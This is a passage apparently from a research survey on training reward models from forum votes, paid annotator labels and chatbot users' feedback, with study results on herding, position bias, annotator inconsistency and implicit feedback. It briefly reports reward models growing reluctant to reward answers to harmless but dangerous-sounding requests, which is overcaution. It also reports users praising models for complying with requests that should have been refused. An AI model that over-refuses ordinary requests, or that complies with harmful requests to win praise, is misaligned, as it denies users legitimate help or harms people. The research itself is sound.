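Agreement with annotators fell to 34.2% when the researchers added only the first kind, rose to 56.5% with the first two, and reached 66.8% with all five. GPT-4 reached 65.4% on the same comparisons, though it was allowed to declare ties. The off-topic answers still helped with a different task, in which the model had to find the top-voted answer among the real answers and about 40 answers to related questions. Its score (the average of one divided by the rank it gave the top-voted answer) rose from 31.2% to 64.3%.

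So the votes needed a lot of help, much of it from ChatGPT, which was itself trained on human feedback. The model was also much smaller than those in which the Anthropic researchers began to see benefits. But size may not be the whole explanation. Rosset and colleagues tested a public 7-billion-parameter reward model that was also trained on Stack Exchange. On another set of machine-written answers, it agreed with annotators 56.1% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

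### Differences between forums

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested votes on a much larger scale with Alibaba's Qwen models. For each question, they sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). On Stack Exchange, they counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums.

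The table shows how often each model picked the right response. "Arena users" measures agreement with Chatbot Arena users' choices. "Known answers" covers mathematics, coding, factual questions and instructions that a program can check. The other three rows are general benchmarks for reward models.

| Test | Reddit | Quora | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM, a public reward model |
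|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 55.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Known answers | 59.4 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 59.5 | 66.1 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 77.0 | 69.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.7 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange beat the other forums on every test and averaged 71.7%, close to ArmoRM's 72.4%. That is impressive for votes that people cast for their own reasons. The comparison does not show that 800,000 votes are as useful as 800,000 labels, because Wang and colleagues do not describe ArmoRM's training data, and ArmoRM is built on a different language model, Llama 3 8B.

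The mathematics column is the most surprising. A model trained only on votes on mathematical answers judged general conversation about as well as one trained on the whole site, which means that little of what it learned about good answers was specific to a subject.

The choice of forum mattered more than the choice of subject. Wang and colleagues initially assumed that the votes were very noisy, and used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to discard comparisons where its ranking differed from the voters'. This filtering raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. They attribute the smaller gain to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. A developer could therefore make a poor forum's votes useful by filtering them, but only with access to a good reward model.

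A model trained only on the discarded Stack Exchange comparisons ranked responses mostly backwards, with an accuracy of 16% to 20% on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues infer that those votes express genuine preferences, and decided against filtering. The inference is weak because they had selected exactly the comparisons where the vote contradicted the reward model. Training on these would teach a model to reverse the reward model's rankings even if the votes were random.

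### Does a bigger lead in votes mean more?

Wang and colleagues found little sign that answers with larger vote leads make more reliable examples. They divided the Stack Exchange comparisons into four groups by the size of the lead, from one or two votes to 11 or more, and trained a model on each. The model trained on the narrowest leads scored about five points lower than the others on RewardBench but highest on RM-Bench, and the four models scored similarly on the remaining tests.

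Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, make the opposite assumption and treat the votes for two answers, v₁ and v₂, as evidence about how likely a reader is to prefer the first:

p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c keeps p near 50% when there are few votes. With c = 1, a score of 101 to 9 gives 91%, and 15 to 14 gives 52%. Ordinary DPO would treat both as certain. In the new version, the model aims for a preference of strength p:

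loss = −p · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−d)

where d is the difference that DPO already calculates between the two answers. The formula for p assumes that each voter chose between the two answers. On Reddit, people can vote for both or never see the later one.

Cho and colleagues trained two SFT models on Stanford's Reddit comparisons, then had an automated judge compare the results with the original SFT models. On one set of general prompts, ordinary DPO made LLaMA 7B much worse, with a win rate of 32.7%. Using the vote counts raised this to 55.4%, but a simpler method that ignores the counts and assumes every comparison has a 30% chance of being wrong reached 52.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from treating the votes as uncertain rather than from knowing which ones were closest. For the smaller Pythia model, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 55.9%, and using the vote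 counts raised this to 57.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Fifteen million comparisons

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange and collected about 15 million comparisons, nearly all the site could supply. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on this data for one pass, and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets made by others. A lower loss means that the model scores the preferred response higher more often or by a more appropriate margin. The results fell into three groups.

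The first group of tests contained deliberately flawed answers. Some were well written but off-topic or incomplete, and others had factual errors inserted. The loss on these answers followed a power law at all three sizes, falling by about the same proportion with each doubling of the data. This is encouraging because such answers are a known weakness of reward models. Rosset and colleagues, by contrast, had to construct off-topic examples before their small model could recognise them.

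Only the largest model improved on all six tests of questions with known answers as the number of votes increased. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some of the harder ones, including graduate-level science questions. The smallest model did not improve on any.

The third group of tests measured agreement with the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, the trained annotators who rated replies in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4 as a judge of helpfulness. With more votes, the loss on these tests soon levelled off or even rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The tests, which Wang and colleagues call "subjective", concern which of two replies to a mostly ordinary request a judge liked better. They do not test moral or political judgement, so the results don't show whether more votes would improve it.

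### Style as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Chatbot Arena users and AI judges tend to like long replies with plenty of headings and bullet points, so a model that stops rewarding length will look worse to them. At first, the vote-trained models relied on length even more than the voters did, but they relied on it less as training went on. Early in training, one model was right on 82% of the comparisons where voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter. Its accuracy then hardly changed on the first group but kept rising on the second.

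To separate style from content, the researchers predicted each judge's verdict from two things at once:

predicted lead = α · (difference in reward) + β · (differences in style)

The style differences cover length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The researchers chose α and β to best fit the verdicts, then compared the result with a fit where β was zero. In effect, this adjusts for style in the same way across reward models, so the remaining differences between them reflect how well they score everything else.

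This correction made a large difference for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, especially with larger models and longer training, but little for HelpSteer2, whose annotators had worked under careful quality control. With it, the 72-billion-parameter model overtook the 7-billion one except on GPT-4's judgements, where it remained slightly behind. Style can therefore explain why model size seemed not to matter, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why training on more votes still brought no improvement. They suggest that voters and judges also differ in ways that nobody has measured.

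Another of their experiments shows that the best amount of training depends on the judge's instructions. A Qwen assistant wrote 256 replies to each prompt, and a model trained on votes picked the best. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, the choices kept improving until the model had trained on about 10 million votes. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is asked only for the best answer from a human point of view, the 72-billion-parameter vote-trained model made its best choices after 600,000 votes.

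### Adding labels to votes

An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps show whether votes reduce the need for labels. They fine-tuned reward models on three existing sets of comparisons, starting either from plain Qwen or from the version trained on 15 million votes. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without and with training on the votes, after correction for style. Each figure is a simple average of the published scores.

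| Tests | 7,000 comparisons (HelpSteer2) | 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 800,000 (RLHFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers (8 tests) | 69.7 → 74.9 | 72.2 → 75.5 | 78.1 → 79.0 |
| Flawed answers (3) | 83.0 → 86.4 | 84.0 → 83.5 | 85.9 → 85.5 |
| Judges' tastes (3) | 80.2 → 81.4 | 80.9 → 81.7 | 82.0 → 82.6 |
| Safety (4) | 89.2 → 90.0 | 90.0 → 89.6 | 87.0 → 86.6 |

The votes helped most where labels were few. On questions with known answers, adding votes raised scores by about five points with 7,000 labeled comparisons and by less than one point with 800,000. The 7,000 comparisons with votes gave better results than 100,000 without them, but worse results than 800,000. This is the closest published evidence to an estimate of how many labels votes can replace, but it is rough because the three sets differ in quality and origin as well as size. Wang and colleagues describe them all as human preferences,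 but UltraFeedback consists of AI feedback. HelpSteer2, which used trained annotators, is the best guide to how much votes can reduce the need for paid labels.

Training on votes made almost no difference to safety, and the small changes went in both directions. The larger models remained good at recognising harmful requests but became more reluctant to reward answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is because an answer about, say, weapons in a video game might contain information that applies to real ones. A developer therefore could not rely on Stack Exchange votes to teach a model when to refuse.

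Better scores on reward-model benchmarks may not produce a better assistant, so the researchers also trained assistants with and without the votes. They trained one of two 72-billion-parameter reward models on votes, then fine-tuned both on Alibaba's own preference data. They used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The votes improved the assistant's score on all eight benchmarks, though two of the three public ones barely changed. On the company's internal tests, the votes raised the coding score from 56.6 to 64.5 and the creative writing score from 73.5 to 78.1. Both assistants depended on the company's preference data, so the experiment supports using votes to supplement labels but doesn't test whether votes can replace them.

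Developers can now check much of a model's mathematics and code with rules, and its factual claims with retrieved documents, so they need reward models mainly for matters of taste. Additional votes did not help with matters of taste, where Wang and colleagues expect more from better annotation methods than from larger collections of votes.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses the preferences of a large model, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories and then frozen, as the standard for judging other reward models. The frozen model can judge any number of new stories, which no group of voters could do. But any bias in the votes becomes part of the standard, so a reward model could agree closely with the frozen model and still disagree with readers.

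## Field studies and surveys of what votes and annotators measure

Researchers mostly tested forum votes against other people's preference judgements, such as the choices of Chatbot Arena users. When the two disagree, this kind of test counts the vote as wrong. But votes only have to be as good as the labels they would replace, so we also need to know how often the labels are wrong.

### A random first vote

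An answer may have many votes because it is good, or because it had a lucky start and later voters followed. Researchers cannot tell these causes apart from scores alone, because good answers also tend to do well early. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated them in *Social influence bias* (*Science*, 2013) by assigning the first vote at random. In a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments on a news discussion site, they gave some new comments an up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone.

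According to MIT News, a random up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Random down-votes led to more down-votes, but other readers also corrected them with up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the up-votes drew in more generous voters. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

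The effect appeared for stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not for economics, IT, general news or fun. Votes may therefore be less independent on topics that involve values than on technical ones, although this doesn't easily explain why business and economics differed.

A 25% rise in upvotes is enough to change training data. In the Python thread, answer A had 40 upvotes and the asker's acceptance, which tied it with answer B under Anthropic's scoring rule. With 50 upvotes, A's score would rise from 6 to 7, and the thread would yield a new comparison favouring the slower method. Herding was absent on IT stories, so such a rise is less likely on a programming forum than on a political one.

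Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit and found a different pattern. A random up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but did not clearly raise the average for comments. A random down-vote lowered posts by 5% and comments by 37%. One possible reason is that Reddit sorts comments by score, so a down-voted comment sinks and fewer people see it and vote it back up. A few very popular comments also dominate these averages, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Both experiments show that one arbitrary vote can change the outcome, but the direction of the bias depends on the site.

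### Early answers, top positions and badges

Stack Exchange normally lists answers by votes. An early answer can collect votes before it has competitors, which keeps it near the top, where more readers see it. Until August 2009, the site listed tied answers from oldest to newest, then switched to random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used this change as a natural experiment on votes for tied answers. They found that even a slightly higher position could raise an answer's chance of getting the vote by up to 30% compared with random order.

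They also paid crowd workers to choose the most correct answer to real questions from a forum for English learners. One group saw a random score for each answer, with the answers sorted by score. Since the scores were unrelated to quality, the top half of the list should have received 50% of the choices, but it received 58% when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight. A second group saw the answers in random order without scores. They also favoured the top of the list when there were eight answers, but slightly favoured the bottom answer when there were two.

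Although position biased the workers' individual choices, random ordering still allowed the researchers to recover a fairly stable ranking. When they averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions it had occupied, the results from separate trials and conditions correlated at 0.80 for eight answers and 0.67 for two. Forum archives lack the protection of random ordering because an answer's position depends on its earlier votes.

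In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) found that voters and askers across 250 Stack Exchange communities seemed to rely on an answer's place in the list and the screen space it filled, and did so more as the number of answers grew. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it. A scoring rule that adds a point for acceptance may therefore count the asker's opinion twice, once directly and once through the voters who followed it.

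Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to estimate these effects on Stack Exchange without an experiment. They used instruments, which are variables that change what readers see, such as an answer's position, but can affect votes only through that change. Their estimates were 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as those from ordinary regression for the effect of an author's gold badges, and up to 1.9 times as large for initial position. Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, presumably because good answers attract both early and late votes. These results depend on the choice of instruments, and data alone cannot prove that an instrument affects votes only through what readers see.

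Stanford's rule for Reddit keeps a comparison only when the later comment scored higher, which accounts for the advantage of posting early. It does not correct for an author's reputation, so it would still keep a comparison in which the later comment scored higher because its author was well known.

### Who votes, and on what?

A vote total does not show who voted. Stanford describes Reddit's users overall as disproportionately male and Western, but the voters on a particular thread may be quite different. Developers therefore cannot easily reweight votes to match a wider population.

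Voters may also know little about what they are rating. Dev and colleagues cite research by Glenski and others which found that most Reddit users do not read the article they vote on. Dev and colleagues also describe an online game that directly tested whether votes match what people prefer when they judge alone. Players judged 400 pairs of images without seeing the votes or rankings, and Reddit scores predicted their judgements poorly. Images are very different from technical answers, so the result may not apply to them.

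### How annotators' backgrounds affect their choices

Paid annotation lets researchers record who made each judgement. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, many about values or controversies, and rated up to four responses on a slider recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset links every rating to the participant's profile.

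In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, giving them average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values; the average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models changed with the participants and the topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in ordinary conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these shifts may be noise, since random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the ten leading models was best. But people still differed when they asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

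Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels of participants choosing one model for everyone. Larger panels generally chose better. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US sample as a whole at least as well but suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw its response alongside three others, where chance would give 25%.

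PRISM supports the objection that labels depend on who provides them. Votes also depend on who casts them, but a developer collecting labels can measure the problem and recruit different people. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### Labels cannot record a preference for a missing response

Some users who tell a chatbot about a bereavement might want a reply that draws on religious faith, and others a secular one. If all the responses annotators see are secular, their choices cannot reveal this difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens often, because different models tend to express similar values.

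A survey asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers picked three of the responses to represent opposite values and a balance between them, and the fourth was a standard response from Meta's Llama. The analysis used two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize security, to self-expression values.

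Participants' choices varied widely within every country, but all 21 language models tested in English leaned towards secular and self-expressive responses. By the researchers' measure, the models matched only 41% of people's preferences. Some of the variation among people may be due to chance. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these two dimensions. If seven concerned each dimension, people who chose at random among the three selected responses would also average near "balanced", with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale.

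Only 15% of sets of four responses sampled independently from one model contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Asking the model instead for four responses that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect on training, using PRISM's prompts and having GPT-4o label which response better expressed a given value. Training on independently sampled responses with SFT, DPO or GRPO barely moved the models towards any of the four values. When the responses were deliberately varied, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Independently sampled responses from 21 models were less useful than varied responses from one model.

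The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so developers can see how opinions divide. Annotators also explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

Natural records may help with this problem. A forum for bereaved people may contain both religious and secular replies that a model would seldom write. But ranking replies by votes would favor whichever kind most of the forum liked, so a developer who wanted both would have to keep them as separate examples. None of these experiments tested whether forum replies cover a wider range of values than model responses do.

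### Annotations without preferences

The labels discussed so far might at least record what each annotator prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues question that too. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. The researchers propose four categories of annotation, illustrated here with repeated ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM:

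| Category | Meaning | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | "Hello" and a polite greeting in return: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret cautiously |
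| Measurement artefact | The annotator is confused, inattentive or misuses the scale | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political claim about insurrection: 63 and 85 | Train on it and allow for disagreement |

In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). The researchers classified the 44 of these pairs in which prompt, response and model were identical, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. The 57% they report as non-attitudes is therefore a share of ratings already known to be inconsistent, and is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification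 also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether an exchange could give someone a reason to prefer it.

Another problem with applying this evidence to preference labels is that PRISM participants usually rated several responses side by side, so the same greeting could get 100 beside three bad responses and 50 beside three better ones. Someone whose slider scores drift may still rank two responses the same way every time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds this kind of noise. Comparisons avoid some of it, but they can also be unstable, and these data don't measure how often.

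For the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a technical rewording of it.

The less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Including them therefore biases the result downward, which is worse than adding random noise. However, someone who rates every dangerous prompt near 100 will automatically look consistent, so the scale may explain part of the gap. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not remove it by recruiting people with different traits.

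Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

- Repeat a question later, to find non-attitudes.
- Reword it without changing its meaning, to find constructed preferences.
- Reverse the order of the responses, to find careless choices.
- Compare answers to different questions about the same value, to see whether the annotator has a coherent position.

These checks would miss annotators who consistently interpret the question differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both could pass every check. The researchers suggest repeating only a small subset of questions to limit the cost, and acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering labels this way produces a better reward model.

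### Do votes and written answers have the same problem?

Voting should produce fewer non-attitudes because it is voluntary. A reader with no opinion can scroll past, but an annotator has to choose. Votes are at least as prone to the other two failures. Visible scores, badges and list positions influence voters' judgements as they form, and a vote on an unread article resembles a measurement artefact. A developer can hide other people's ratings from annotators and shuffle the responses, but cannot rerun an old forum thread under better conditions. The repeat test is also impossible when the archive contains only totals.

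Writing an answer takes more effort than moving a slider, so few people will write three paragraphs when they have nothing to say. They may still have formed their views on the spot, and they may write to amuse readers or win votes. But the text at least contains reasons that others can examine, as do the explanations in Community Alignment. None of the studies above asked forum contributors the same question again some months later, which would help test whether written answers reflect more stable views than labels do.

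### Errors that average out

Collecting more judgements reduces an error only if the error varies independently from one judgement to the next. If individual ratings have random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 independent ratings has noise of 2 points, and the average of 10,000 has noise of 0.2. A 13-point bias shared by all the raters stays at 13 points no matter how many ratings are averaged.

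InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which could have two very different explanations. Each labeler might independently pick the better response 83.6% of the time, and a majority of five would then be right 97% of the time. Or labelers might all agree on 45% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 55%, in which case extra labels would only measure the split more precisely. Asking the same labelers some of the questions again would help distinguish the two, since their answers should change more often if the disagreements come from careless mistakes than if they come from settled views.

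Herding makes votes within a thread depend on each other, so a thousand votes may contain much less information than a thousand independent judgements. Across many threads, however, lucky first votes should help good and bad answers about equally. If readers would prefer one kind of answer to another 90% of the time, but luck reverses a fifth of the recorded comparisons, the preferred kind still wins 74% of them. A reward model would then learn a lead of 1.0 instead of 2.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, which underestimates the preference but gets its direction right.

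Biases connected to the text itself do not cancel out like this. Long answers fill more of the screen, and authors with gold badges may write in similar ways. A reward model's input doesn't include the badge, but the model can learn to reward that style of writing, much as the WorldPM models initially relied on length. Adding threads from the same site makes the model more confident in the mistake. Randomising answer positions and hiding names would reduce bias in new judgements, and a developer could use a small sample of these to help estimate the bias in the old votes.

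Collecting more votes from Reddit or more labels from one team gives a more accurate picture of those voters or annotators, but not of people outside the group. Developers also can't learn how people would rate a response they never saw by collecting more judgements of the same responses. They have to offer different responses, either by asking a model for more varied ones or by adding replies that people have already written.

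## Evidence from deployed assistants and published training recipes

People who use a chatbot react to its responses in passing by thanking it, complaining, rephrasing their question, or copying the answer and leaving. These signals are scattered through millions of conversations, and their meaning is often unclear.

### Feedback inside conversations

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for explicit feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 223 conversations with more than one user message and found feedback in 77, about a third.

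| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the response | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and explained it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without explaining it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Users rarely praise an answer and more often complain, probably because a complaint may get them a better one. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found a similar imbalance in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of users' messages as requests for another attempt that included some feedback, and only 1.25% as positive.

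Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral, to extract 173,859 examples of feedback from the 334,319 longer conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. On the conversations annotated by hand, though, only 58 of its 134 extractions were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. If the same share of the full set were correct, about 75,000 of the extracted examples would be genuine.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 8,448 responses that users had apparently praised. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model to the pre-trained one 78% of the time. However, a pre-trained model has not learned to act as an assistant, so almost any chat data should help. When the researchers used the same number of randomly chosen responses, the rate was 75%, so the users' approval accounts for only about three points. The rate rose to 79% when they added responses that users had criticised and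 trained with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

Praise can also be a poor training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused, or to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised response would reinforce the model's compliance with such requests.

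Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new responses to requests from WildChat, either with or without first reading the user's complaint about the original response. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 conversations of each kind and tested them on MT-Bench's short questions and WildBench's longer, harder requests from real users.

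| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants. A model trained to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

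### Noisy feedback or poor judges?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest. They accept that much of it is personal. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and later add that it should be vegan, but a vegan recipe isn't a better answer for everyone who asks about pasta. They had a model discard such feedback, which removed about half of the examples.

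With the remaining feedback, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of responses, compared with 70% when it revised them without seeing the feedback. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions. It preferred the fixed one only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen, with ties counted as misses. If AI judges often overlook such corrections, benchmark scores based on their judgments will understate the benefit of training on feedback.

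The fix rates are less impressive than they look, because a response counts as fixed if it addresses the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. For real conversations, the automatic test for fixes also agreed poorly with a human check, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A cleaner experiment supports the criticism of AI judges by showing that they miss real corrections. The researchers inserted errors into good answers, such as a reversed condition in code. The automatic test agreed well with people on these errors (0.81), but the judge chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had made the revisions. These experiments revised individual responses without training a model, so we cannot tell from them whether Liu and colleagues would have found better results on WildBench with a better judge.

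### Training on dissatisfaction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, use complaints differently, without a stronger model to write the improved responses:

1. Take a response that dissatisfied a user.
2. Show the model in training the whole conversation, including the complaint, and ask it for a better response.
3. Train with DPO, with the new response as chosen and the original as rejected.
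4. Repeat with fresh responses from the updated model.

The data for DRIFT came from 88,920 WildChat conversations. GPT-4 had labelled 12% of these as containing dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, using criteria it derived from conversations where users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Before applying DRIFT, the researchers trained the models on 491 pairs in which a user disliked one response and liked the next. The table gives results for two Qwen2.5 assistants, with AlpacaEval 2 win rates corrected for length.

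| | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| Then two rounds of SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Then two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7 | 44.9 |

Training with SPIN, which used responses that satisfied users as demonstrations, made both Qwen models much worse. The researchers suspect that a fixed set of satisfying responses becomes less useful as the model changes. Those responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the Qwen models may also have had little to gain from imitating them. DRIFT relies only on the weaker assumption that the model's new attempt is better than a response a user disliked.

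DRIFT improved both models on WildBench, although its requests come from the same source as the training data. On AlpacaEval 2, the 491 pairs produced most of the smaller model's gain, and two rounds of DRIFT slightly lowered the larger model's score.

The researchers also replaced the users' complaints with AI feedback, taking the rejected responses from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored them. Neither source was clearly better. The reported WildBench gains from AI feedback were 2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 from real dissatisfaction.

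Jin and colleagues at Meta also had a model rewrite responses after reading users' feedback, but their best score on AlpacaEval 2, 77.9%, came from another method. They summarised each user's preferences from past conversations, sampled 64 responses to a request, and had an existing reward model rank them using the summary. Users' conversations therefore informed the comparisons but didn't supply them. Pooling everyone's feedback could also train a model to give answers that a large minority dislike, since half of the 5,000 users they studied preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones.

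Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a reward model nor a classifier to find the complaints. They calculate how the user's next message changes the model's probability for each token of the earlier response:

signal = log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation)

For example, a user asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence and objects. With the objection in its context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. A word whose probability fell from 20% to 2% would have a signal of −2.3. An irrelevant next message should change the probabilities very little.

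Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations in this way raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9%, and Qwen3-4B's from 37.9% to 46.1%. The method relies on the model's existing ability to understand complaints. Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises the reward of the user in the conversation, which is a good objective only if users reward what is good for them.

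### When users stay silent

Most responses get no explicit feedback. The DRIFT paper cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users are willing to give any. Apps can also record actions such as copying a response, but it would be a mistake to treat every uncopied response as a bad one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write a copy as the product of two conditions:

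copied = liked × acted

Each term is 1 or 0, so the app records a copy only if the user both liked the response and was inclined to act. Consider two invented kinds of response:

| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like the response | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those users who copy it | 50% | 5% |
| Recorded copy rate | 30% | 4% |
| Uncopied responses that users liked | 43% | 79% |

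Users like the conversational replies more but copy them far less. A reward model trained to predict copying would favour the factual answers.

The proposed correction, ImplicitRM, trains one estimator for L, the probability that a user likes a response, and another for A, the probability that the user is inclined to act. If the user did not copy the response, the probability that they liked it anyway is

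L(1 − A) / (1 − LA)

For the conversational replies, this is 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.96, or 79%. ImplicitRM therefore treats each uncopied reply as 79% liked and 21% disliked, instead of entirely disliked. It recalculates these shares as the two estimators improve.

A serious difficulty is that copy rates measure only the product of L and A. A copy rate of 4% could also mean that 5% of users like the replies and 80% of those copy them, in which case users liked only 1% of the uncopied replies. The paper proves that the correction is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, but copying data alone cannot show that they are. The learner needs other information, such as what the underlying language model already represents about good and bad answers.

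The tests simulated copying on three datasets with known ratings. The researchers divided the responses into good and bad, then randomly marked some of the good ones as "copied". They measured how much of the variation in the hidden ratings each reward model explained. A model trained with uncopied responses labeled as disliked explained 12% on HelpSteer, 15% on UltraFeedback and 55% on a safety dataset. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, and the best of the existing corrections explained 28%, 48% and 75%.

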